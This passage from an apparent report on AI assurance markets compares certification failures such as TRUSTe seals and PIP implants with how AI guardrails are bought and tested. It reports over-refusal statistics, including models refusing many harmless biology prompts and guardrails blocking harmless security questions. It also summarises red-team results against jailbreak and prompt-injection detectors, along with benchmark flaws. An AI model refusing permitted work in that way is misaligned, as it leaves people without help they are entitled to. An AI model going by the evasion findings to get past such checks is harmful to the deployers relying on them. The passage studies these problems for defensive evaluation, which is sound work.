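Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open. Competition two blocks away explains only part of the leniency. They also cite studies estimating that garages using older exhaust-pipe tests, which are easier to manipulate, fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

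In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of the garages, some undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. But neither the driver nor the mechanic had any reason to report a false pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust didn't know the pass was false.

### Why bad websites bought privacy seals

Drivers in New York have to take an emissions test. When certification is voluntary, the companies that apply may differ from those that don't.

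TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal they could display beside their sign-up forms. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million popular websites. Edelman's data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

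By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Because the ratio is below 1, a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less.

TRUSTe could have produced this result even if it failed bad sites more often than good ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 websites are bad. Half of the bad sites apply for a seal, but only 100 of the 900 good ones do. The certifier passes 95 of the 100 good applicants and 37 of the 50 bad ones.

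| | Good sites | Bad sites | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Applicants | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Sites with a seal | 95 | 37 | 28% |
| Sites without a seal | 805 | 63 | 7% |

The certifier's check improves the pool of applicants slightly, but not enough to offset the higher share of bad sites that apply. Bad sites have more reason to apply because a seal is worth more to them. A well-known retailer gains little from one, while an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses needs to look safe. A strict check would deter such sites, but under a weak one they pay the same fee as everyone else and usually pass.

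TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are consistent with his conclusion, since the certifier in the example also turns away 12% of its applicants. A better defence is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies, so a site could send its users any number of emails and still comply. Edelman's answer is that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, although TRUSTe's own terms told users not to rely on it.

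He also found that TRUSTe's members became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those certified in January 2006. This comparison assumes that sites had not changed, because he had only recent test results. He attributes the decline to later applicants profiting from the reputation that respectable early members had given the seal, while visitors were slow to notice. TRUSTe did little to stop this. It revoked two certificates in ten years, and it did not require any member to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

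A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Its approvals were slow, few sites joined, and it later closed to new applicants.

The early members of an AI certification scheme may likewise be a poor guide to later ones. If every bank required a certificate before buying a chatbot, good and bad suppliers would all have to apply, and this kind of selection would mostly disappear. The certificate's value would then depend on how strict the assessor was.

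### The PIP breast implants

European law requires breast implants to be certified before sale. The manufacturer hires a notified body, a firm that a national government has authorised to assess products. The EU AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some high-risk AI systems. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany, which certified its quality system. From late 2002 until 2010, PIP made implants with a cheap industrial silicone that the certificate did not cover. About 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*.

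Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law had required of a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the implants or check the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law.

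The French litigation therefore depended on whether TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. A factory that makes 10,000 implants a month with 300 grams of gel in each needs three tonnes of gel. If its order forms show one tonne, the rest must have come from somewhere else. PIP's auditors had seen similar figures. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, noted that PIP had bought too little approved gel for its output, and none in 2004. The auditors had also found serious and repeated problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints. The court held that, together, these signs justified an unannounced visit.

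It also criticised the auditors for playing down the problems they found, recommending that PIP keep its certificate and growing steadily closer to the company. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° T 21-14.843* (2023), an appeal court had concluded that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy on their November 2004 visit, more than five years before the fraud was discovered.

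TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents the company's position that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP systematically hid any sign of the unapproved gel. The criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud. It could still have been negligent, because PIP hid its purchases of the unapproved gel but not how little approved gel it had bought.

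Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable in the PIP case. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that every German court to rule on a PIP case before the EU judgment had found TÜV Rheinland not liable. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the Cour de cassation's decisions of May 2023 definitively confirmed TÜV Rheinland's responsibility, but the court also quashed parts of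 the appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon.

The law these courts applied may have given assessors an incentive to examine less. A notified body had a duty to investigate once it had evidence of a problem, but one that never opened the purchase records would not have had that evidence. Jones Day (2019) explains that the 2018 decision relied on the auditors' own statement that they had checked PIP's raw-material records.

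An AI assessor could compare records in the same way. If a bank's chatbot supplier provides logs of 100,000 conversations a month, but the model developer's invoices to the supplier cover enough use for about 300,000, the logs are probably incomplete. The supplier can delete embarrassing conversations more easily than it can alter another company's bills.

### Auditors who return to the same factory

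The French court's remark about closeness raises the question of whether familiarity usually makes auditors lenient. Clothing companies and other brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses data from 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009.

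The factory audits that Short and colleagues studied found 6.5 violations on average. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer. The researchers compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had, which helps account for any problems fixed between visits. The auditing firm assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending auditors back to the better factories.

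Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. If the two effects combine as assumed in the statistical model, a familiar auditor paid by the supplier would report about 5.7 violations where a new auditor paid by the brand would report 6.5. Neither effect is large, but a single missed violation can be fatal. It was in Pakistan in 2012, when a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked emergency exits, at a factory that auditors had certified weeks earlier.

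Nobody knows how many violations each factory really had, so returning auditors may report fewer partly because they know which faults are trivial. Short and colleagues think it more likely that these auditors look again at what they noticed last time and come to see things as the managers do. Training, unlike familiarity, was associated with more reported violations, with 0.14 more for each extra course the team's best-trained member had taken. For a bank, this suggests that changing the individual assessor periodically and asking about her training could be worthwhile, even if the assessment firm stays the same.

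### Underwriters Laboratories

People who want a model for AI certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on electrical goods across the United States. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago for insurers who were worried about fires from electric lighting. The next year, with their support, he opened the testing laboratory that became UL. The insurers paid for fire damage, so they would lose money if the laboratory approved a dangerous product.

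UL's engineers test products by deliberately misusing them. They might drape cloth over an electric heater, block its fan or tip it over, then record whether anything ignites or exceeds a temperature limit. The procedure and the limit are in the standard, so another laboratory can repeat the test on another heater from the same production line.

A manufacturer that passes can use the UL mark, but UL's inspectors keep visiting its factory, normally without warning. They compare the heaters coming off the line with a detailed description of the approved design, including its switches and wiring, and may send samples back to the laboratory. A manufacturer that substitutes a cheaper part can lose the right to the mark. TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make this kind of check at PIP.

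Manufacturers now pay UL for its tests and inspections, so it too is paid by the companies it assesses, and it has competitors. Neither fact has destroyed the mark's reputation, perhaps because insurers, retailers and local building inspectors care whether a product is safe, and because fires leave evidence.

UL's share of the credit is harder to establish. Electrical fires also depend on wiring, building codes and circuit breakers, all of which improved over the same century, and UL's record has received far less scrutiny than Edelman gave TRUSTe's. UL's method also works best for hazards that engineers already understand. Self-balancing scooters called hoverboards began to catch fire in 2015, but UL had no standard for their complete electrical systems until the following year.

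AI assurance meets some of UL's conditions. Two laboratories could run the same 1,000 conversations on the same version of a bank's chatbot. If its true error rate were 3%, their results would usually differ by less than 1.5 percentage points. Tests that depend on a human attacker's ingenuity would be harder to repeat. A heater faces much the same dangers in every kitchen, but a chatbot that is safe for questions about opening hours may be unsafe for questions about fees.

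Software has one advantage over heaters, because every copy can be identical. An inspector could record a cryptographic hash of the chatbot's instructions and fee schedule, which is a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them, and use it later to confirm that they were still the ones tested. The language model is harder to check because its developer usually runs it on its own computers and may update it without giving the supplier any way to compute a hash.

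Insurers of AI systems also have much shorter records of claims to learn from than fire insurers do.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

| Market | Who bears the loss from a bad pass | Whether someone else can repeat the test | Whether the item stays the same | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the exhaust | Yes, on the same car | Not if the mechanic alters it for the test | State inspectors, for a small share of cars |
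| Privacy seals | Visitors to the site | Yes, with automated software | No, the owner can change it at any time | Users, through complaints |
| PIP implants | Patients | Yes, by analysing the gel | No, PIP changed the gel | TÜV Rheinland, mostly through documents |
| Supplier factories | Workers, and the brand's reputation | Partly, since conditions vary from day to day | No | Later auditors, sometimes the same people |
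| UL | Users and their insurers | Yes, on another unit | Mostly, if the factory keeps to the design | UL's inspectors, at the factory |

Payment by the client does not by itself explain failure, because UL's clients pay too. The factory audits suggest that such payment still makes results somewhat more lenient. A handful of cases cannot show how much each variable matters, especially since UL does well on every one.

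Who bears the loss matters most when the party bearing it can influence the assessment. Patients had far more at stake than any fire insurer but had no say in how TÜV Rheinland audited PIP. The insurers behind UL could support a strict laboratory and use its results in setting their terms. A bank that has to compensate customers for its chatbot's mistakes is in a similar position, since it can refuse a supplier whose assessor it doesn't trust.

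A repeatable test helps only if somebody repeats it. A laboratory could have analysed PIP's gel at any time, and a second garage could have retested any car in New York. Edelman could show that TRUSTe's seal was weak because SiteAdvisor's software had tested half a million sites without asking their owners. A bank's customers could likewise test its chatbot by asking it questions, but only the bank and its supplier could check the logs.

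When a certified product can change, the date of the last check matters as much as its thoroughness. PIP's implants may have matched their certificate until late 2002. A routine model update can also leave a chatbot that no longer matches its certificate, even if the supplier has deceived no one.

Repeat inspections have to examine the product itself. TÜV Rheinland returned to PIP for years and still missed the fraud. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to UL's factory visit would be for an assessor to test the live version without warning and compare it with the version that was certified.

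## False positives and what guardrail buyers can observe

A bank that buys a guardrail can watch it work all day, while a certificate gives the bank only one result a year. This should make guardrails easier to judge than other AI assurance products, but the bank can easily see only one of the two kinds of mistake a guardrail makes. If the guardrail blocks a customer's harmless question (a false positive), the log records the block and the customer may complain. If it lets an attack through (a false negative), the log shows what looks like an ordinary conversation.

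### Setting the threshold

A guardrail's classifier gives some harmless messages higher scores than some attacks, so a lower blocking threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Only a better classifier can reduce missed attacks and false positives at once.

Vendors may let the customer choose the balance between false positives and false negatives. *Policies*, part of the security company Check Point's instructions for its guardrail, lists four settings, from L1 ("Lenient", with very few false positives) to L4 ("Paranoid", with very few false negatives). L4 is the default, and Check Point warns customers to adjust their policies to avoid a high false-positive rate.

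Suppose a busy chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its guardrail has two settings.

| | Strict setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of attacks caught | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Attacks that pass per day | 10 | 40 |
| Share of blocked requests that were attacks | 0.9% | 5.7% |

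Switching from the strict to the permissive setting avoids about 9,000 false blocks a day but lets 30 more attacks through, which is 300 false blocks avoided for each extra attack. The permissive setting is therefore better for the deployer unless a missed attack harms it more than about 300 false blocks do.

### Whose costs count

The deployer does not bear the full cost of either mistake. Let *c* be what a false block costs the deployer, and *H* the total harm from a missed attack. Let *t* be the chance that somebody traces the harm to the deployer's chatbot, and *s* the share of the harm that the deployer bears if they do. A missed attack then costs the deployer *s* × *t* × *H* on average, and it prefers the permissive setting when

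*s* × *t* × *H* < 300 × *c*

Suppose a false block costs the deployer £2 in staff time, because some blocked customers phone instead. A missed attack does £5,000 of harm, and the deployer must cover half of that if the attack is traced, which has a 2% chance. A missed attack therefore costs the deployer £50 on average, far below the £600 that would justify the strict setting. The chance of tracing would have to exceed 24% for the strict setting to be worthwhile to the deployer.

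The strict setting becomes the better choice when harm to everyone is counted. If each false block also wastes £3 of the customer's time, its total cost is £5, and 300 of them cost £1,500, which is less than the £5,000 of harm from one missed attack. Switching to the permissive setting saves the deployer £16,500 a day but raises the total cost to everyone, including the deployer, by £105,000 a day.

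Most classifiers allow more than two settings. If the score is an accurate probability *p* that a message is an attack, blocking the message costs the deployer (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, and letting it through costs *p* × *s* × *t* × *H*. The deployer should therefore block the message when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *s* × *t* × *H*)

With these figures, the deployer's threshold is 3.8%. Including everyone's costs would lower it to 5 / 5,005, or 0.1%. The deployer lets through all messages that fall between the two thresholds, although blocking them would do more good than harm.

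The gap arises because the deployer bears 40% of the loss from a false block but only 1% of the expected harm from a missed attack. If the shares were reversed, the deployer would block too much. A benefits office whose applicants have nowhere else to go might overblock in this way, since it would lose little by blocking them and could be badly embarrassed by one published mistake. Liability rules and guardrail warranties can change these shares.

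The formula also assumes that the scores are accurate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines attacks that a detector scores as almost certainly safe. These are especially dangerous because the application relies on the score and proceeds. A detector can look well calibrated across all its traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless, and still give attacks very inaccurate scores.

### What a buyer sees during a trial

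A buyer who tried both settings of the example guardrail for two weeks each would see about 126,000 fewer false blocks under the permissive one. That setting would also let through 420 more attacks, but the log would not identify them as attacks. If each had a 2% chance of being traced to the chatbot, investigators would eventually trace about eight of them, probably after the buyer had signed the contract.

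The buyer can also measure the guardrail's response time and see its price. So a vendor that reduces false positives or delay can demonstrate the improvement in a trial. If it spends the same money on raising detection from 60% to 90%, with the same false-positive rate, the buyer sees no improvement. The guardrail may look worse, because it is slower or costs more. Vendors that compete on what buyers can see will therefore compete on false positives and speed. The cheapest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold, which requires no research.

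Vendors' tools can reinforce this. Check Point's *Configuring policies in SaaS AI Guardrails* describes a simulator that shows how often each of the four settings would have flagged the customer's own traffic over the past 30 days. If the guardrail blocks too many people, the instructions are to stop enforcing blocks, find the cause, adjust the policy and resume once the detection rate has gone down. This is sensible advice when users are angry, but the rate would go down whether the new setting produced fewer false positives or missed more attacks, and the customer can't tell which from unlabelled past traffic.

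At least one large customer looked at both false positives and missed attacks. Dropbox's *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* reports that several of the company's product teams worried about delay, which Lakera, the guardrail's maker, reduced sevenfold for long prompts. Dropbox reported some false positives to Lakera, but it also shared its own research on attacks and helped Lakera detect more malicious prompts, work that few buyers have a research team to do.

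### Evidence for a race to low false-positive rates

Some advertising fits the prediction. When Lakera (2025) announced new features for its guardrail in autumn 2025, it promised false-positive rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%", up to 90% less noise within three weeks and a delay under 40 milliseconds for short prompts. It called false positives "a credibility killer" and gave no rate for missed attacks. But when Check Point announced that it was buying Lakera, it advertised detection above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and a delay under 50 milliseconds. Vendors evidently think buyers care about detection too, even if it is the hardest of these figures for buyers to check.

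Check Point's default setting, "Paranoid", is evidence against the idea that vendors are simply racing to reduce false positives. A vendor that cared only about avoiding complaints probably wouldn't choose it. Customers can loosen the setting afterwards, and the settings they use would be better evidence about the market than the default.

Independent tests show that guardrails both miss harmful inputs and flag harmless ones. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised guardrails and general-purpose models told to act as guardrails. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor. By contrast, they note, a rival ranking, the AI Guardrails Index, is published by a vendor whose own products come top in most categories. *BELLS-O* measured detection and false positives for direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts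 written to get round a model's safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text the model reads, such as an email).

Lakera Guard in its default form caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. This is consistent with the advertised false positive rate of less than 0.5%, because ordinary customers rarely write like that. Waibl and colleagues also chose to call such requests harmless, but a vendor could reasonably argue that its product should stop anyone who writes in the style of an attack. Still, every specialised jailbreak detector they tested flagged more than a quarter of these requests on average, so any effort by vendors to eliminate false positives had made little progress on requests of this kind.

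Two other papers tested guardrails on different material. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of policy violations and on prompt injections against AI agents. *TRACE* (2026) measured the false negative and false positive rates of 18 guardrail models. Some missed a great deal, while others blocked far too much. PolyGuard-8B was among the more balanced.

| Guardrail and test | Source | Attacks or harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
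|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (default), jailbreaks | Waibl and colleagues | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Lakera Guard (default), prompt injections | Waibl and colleagues | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard, prompt injections | Waibl and colleagues | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict mode), direct harmful requests | Waibl and colleagues | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, curated violations | *What Can Be Enforced?* | 85% | 9% |
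| Llama Guard 3, injections against agents | *What Can Be Enforced?* | 54% | 10% |
| PolyGuard-8B, harmful prompts | *TRACE* | 90.4% | 9.1% |

The rows come from different tests, so buyers cannot use them to rank the products, but they show how much a product's figures depend on its task. Llama Guard 3 had almost the same rate of false blocks in both of its tests, but it missed 15% of the violations in one and 46% of the attacks in the other. A buyer who watched only false blocks would not have noticed that difference.

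A low false-positive rate can also come from a guardrail that rarely blocks anything. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while JBShield rejected one and GradSafe three. Llama Guard was also better at stopping attacks, and the paper attributes the other two guardrails' low rates to more permissive detection rules. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Content Safety had a false-positive rate of zero on a set of legal text, while Llama Guard 2 averaged 90%. Software that let everything through would also have scored zero, so Azure's rate alone doesn't show that it is the better guardrail.

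The closest thing to evidence of a race comes from the general-purpose models that Waibl and colleagues tested. They compared six pairs of related models. In five pairs, the newer or larger model had a lower false positive rate, and in three of those five it also caught fewer jailbreaks. GPT-5.4, for instance, flagged 12.5% of harmless requests, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but its detection rate also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. Competition on visible errors would produce this pattern. However, OpenAI did not sell either model as a guardrail, and it may have been responding to complaints about chatbots that refuse too much.

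The evidence for a race is therefore thin. Buyers have an incentive to prefer guardrails with few false positives, and some vendors heavily advertise low false-positive rates. But none of these studies followed the same commercial guardrails over several years at the settings customers used. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether vendors have been giving up detection to please buyers or improving their classifiers.

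Some guardrails are also better than the argument might suggest. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested five guardrails on the market and judged none good enough for high-stakes use. General-purpose models given a very simple instruction did better. A year later, Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised guardrails matched general-purpose models on direct harmful requests and responded about five times as fast, but did worse on jailbreaks.

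### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic builds guardrails for its own models and has published their refusal rates and the results of attacks on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that the company trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many for a commercial product. A later version blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without it. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

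Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for this version by capping false positives and then choosing the settings that caught the most attacks within those caps. On one set of ordinary multi-turn conversations, for example, they allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point. This is a reasonable way to build a usable product, but it leaves open whether the harm from the remaining attacks would justify more refusals.

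The next generation improved on both errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a lightweight first check on every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra compute but doesn't block anyone. In a month of tests on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% in compute and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's.

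That comparison overstates the new design's improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older kind of system, and their version refused 0.073% of traffic. The new design's refusal rate is about 32% lower than that, so much of the 87% drop may come from changes in thresholds or traffic.

The security figures are also less certain than they look, because the final comparison depends on a single discovery. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the older system, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the new system were no safer than the old, they would have expected to find 3.7 weaknesses in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement is probably real, since the intermediate designs also did better than the old system.

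Anthropic runs its classifiers itself, pays for the computing, hears from the users they block and would suffer if its model helped someone build a weapon. It therefore had reason to measure both false positives and missed harmful requests, and it found a design that reduced both. A guardrail vendor whose customers see only false positives has less reason to pay for that research.

### Why low false-positive rates are worth having

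False positives harm users. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a person can sometimes rephrase a question after a chatbot refuses it, but a guardrail in front of the chatbot stops the message from reaching it. They found that harmless questions about security are especially likely to be blocked because they share words with attacks. A bank customer who pastes in a scammer's message and asks whether it is genuine could easily be blocked, even though she may be the customer who most needs an answer.

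The same problem affects models that refuse on their own. In *RefusalBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of harmless biology research prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones. A researcher who got that many refusals would probably switch to another model, perhaps one with fewer safeguards.

False alarms can also reduce the number of attacks that people catch. Suppose the guardrail sends alerts to a security team instead of blocking requests, and the team reads 1,000 alerts a day, picked at random. The strict setting in the earlier example produces about 10,090 alerts, 90 of them attacks, so the team would find about nine. The permissive setting produces 1,060 alerts, 60 of them attacks, so the team would find about 57. The team could find more at the strict setting by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, but that amounts to raising the threshold. Lakera has an interest in arguing that noisy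 tools lose their users' trust, but the argument is right.

This is a reason for deployers to be strict only where attacks are more common or do more harm, rather than everywhere. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted fraud, recommends checks at high-value decisions, such as a call back before a large transfer. In its example, a defence with the same error rates as the strict setting faces attacks in 1% of interactions, and 47.6% of its interventions stop a real attack. In the million-request example, where attacks make up 0.01% of traffic, the figure is 0.9%. The bank could use the permissive setting for questions about opening hours and the strict one for requests to change a payee.

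### Why test scores overstate protection

Many tests contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations of software that is meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. In test sets that mixed attacks with harmless activity, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the examples. By Bayes' rule, a higher share of attacks raises precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The strict setting in the earlier example has a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half attacks, but 0.9% on the chatbot's real traffic with the same error rates.

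A detector's measured precision also depends on which harmless examples it is tested on. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector that would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. Its precision was 7.6% on their full mix of harmless sessions, 11.7% on the easy ones alone and 3.9% on the ones that most resembled attacks. A vendor could therefore triple its measured precision by testing on the easy sessions instead of those that most resemble attacks.

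A classifier may also have learned to recognise quirks of the test data instead of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that read the full text of agent activity, using two collections. When they trained and tested it on different parts of the same collection, it scored 0.996. A score of 1 means the detector ranks every attack above every harmless session, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they trained it on the other collection, it scored 0.520. One reason for the drop was that at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every successful attack in the test collection and in none of the harmless sessions. A program that only searched for those phrases would have scored 0.998.

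*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a smaller gap with 18 collections of prompts. Classifiers scored 8.0 to 16.5 points higher, out of 100, in ordinary testing than on a collection excluded from their training data. Researchers built these classifiers for the study, so the gap may differ for commercial products, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

Even careful testers can create such clues by accident. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored Mistral model to write some of their test prompts, and a small Mistral model then caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than the other systems. They suspected that it was detecting text from a related model. After they used other software to reword the prompts, its score fell to 94%, and the other systems' scores changed little.

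Fixing the errors a test reveals doesn't necessarily fix the others. Shire and Kim trained a detector that scored very well on a standard test but blocked 31% of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more harmless examples to its training nearly eliminated false blocks on prompts the researchers had written, but most of the false blocks on the public prompts remained. No threshold kept the false-block rate on the public prompts below 10% while maintaining the high score on the standard test.

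Defences do much worse still against attackers who adapt to them, which a fixed list of prompts cannot measure.

### What a buyer should ask for

The buyer should ask for the false-positive and detection rates, both measured at the setting it will use. Otherwise, a vendor could accurately quote the detection rate from the "Paranoid" setting and the false-positive rate from the "Lenient" one.

Next, the buyer needs to know which attacks and which harmless requests the figures are based on. For the bank, the harmless requests should include questions about scams from worried customers, and the attacks should be ones the vendor did not use in training. The test should also cover the languages the bank's customers use. People in the AI security industry told Schulhoff that evaluations rely too heavily on English, even though attackers are known to use translation.

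Finally, each rate needs a confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the result. Lakera's *Baselining Performance Metrics* sensibly advises customers to run their own tests on labelled examples before installing its guardrail. In its main example, the guardrail catches 48 of 50 attacks and wrongly flags three of 950 harmless prompts. The detection rate is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 99%. The false-positive rate is 0.3%, with an interval from 0.1% to 0.9%. On a million requests a day, that interval covers about 1,000 to more than 9,000 false blocks, nearly the whole distance between the permissive and strict settings. Lakera's simpler example has only ten attacks, so even a guardrail that catches 74% of attacks has a 5% chance of catching all ten.

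Independent benchmarks have the same limitation. Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate of 0.0% in the test of direct harmful requests is based on 300 harmless prompts. A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts in the long run would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% would have a 74% chance.

A buyer needs roughly 400 attacks to measure a detection rate of about 90% to within three percentage points, and about 15,000 harmless requests to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points. For the harmless requests, the bank can run the guardrail over past conversations without blocking anyone and read only the flagged ones, which would number about 150 at a 1% false-positive rate. Attacks are harder to obtain, and the bank would probably have to pay a tester with no ties to the vendor to write them.

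The bank could also keep testing the guardrail after buying it. If it slipped 20 known attacks into the traffic each week, at times the vendor could not predict, it would have more than 1,000 results after a year and could estimate the detection rate to within about two percentage points. Missed attacks would appear in the same monthly report as complaints about false blocks. The bank would have to keep replacing the planted attacks, because a vendor that learned to recognise them could block them while catching few others.

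## Liability shifting between vendor, deployer and assessor

A guardrail that the bank tests every week will still miss some attacks, and a chatbot makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Liability shifting means changing who bears the resulting losses, through a contract, a disclaimer or a law. Reducing risk means making those losses smaller or less likely. If the chatbot supplier agrees to reimburse the bank for customers' claims, just as many customers will get wrong answers unless the agreement gives the supplier enough reason to improve the chatbot.

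### One wrong answer and the companies behind it

Suppose the chatbot gave 4,000 customers the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment, and each of them lost £900, or £3.6 million in all. The bank blames the supplier, which built the chatbot. The supplier replies that the bank uploaded an old version of its rules, or that the developer's model misread them. The developer replies that it warned in its terms that answers may be wrong and need checking. The guardrail vendor says its software blocks harmful content, which doesn't include wrong dates. The assessor certified the supplier's management system but never tested the chatbot's answers. The bank might also tell its customers that they should have phoned to check, and several of these replies could be true at once.

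The customers' best claim is against the bank, because they dealt with the bank. A tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

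The bank would then try to recover its money, but its contracts would probably make that difficult. Business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the product is accurate. They may include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims, but for AI products this often covers copyright claims and not bad advice. They also usually cap each side's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

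The fees in the next table are invented. In this example, the supplier bought the model, the guardrail and the certificate, every contract caps liability at one year's fees, and every claim succeeds up to that cap.

| Company | Fees received in a year | Share of the £3.6 million it finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | None from this chain | £3,350,000 |
| Supplier | £250,000 | £60,000 |
| Developer | £90,000 | £90,000 |
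| Guardrail vendor | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Assessor | £40,000 | £40,000 |

The bank bears 93% of the loss even though it wins every argument. The cap also weakens the supplier's incentive to prevent the loss. If £20,000 of extra testing cut the yearly chance of this error from 5% to 3%, the expected yearly loss would fall by £72,000, but the supplier's own exposure, before it recovers anything from others, would fall by only £5,000. The testing would not pay for itself for the supplier unless the cap were at least £1 million, four times its yearly fee.

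There is still a reasonable case for caps. Without one, a 5% chance of a £3.6 million claim would cost the supplier an average of £180,000 a year, out of fees of £250,000. The supplier would have to charge much more or refuse the work. The bank also controls things the supplier can't, such as which rules it uploads and how many customers it sends to the chatbot. A bank that accepts a low cap should pay for the extra testing itself, which would be well worth the £20,000 cost.

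### When an assessor answers to people who did not hire it

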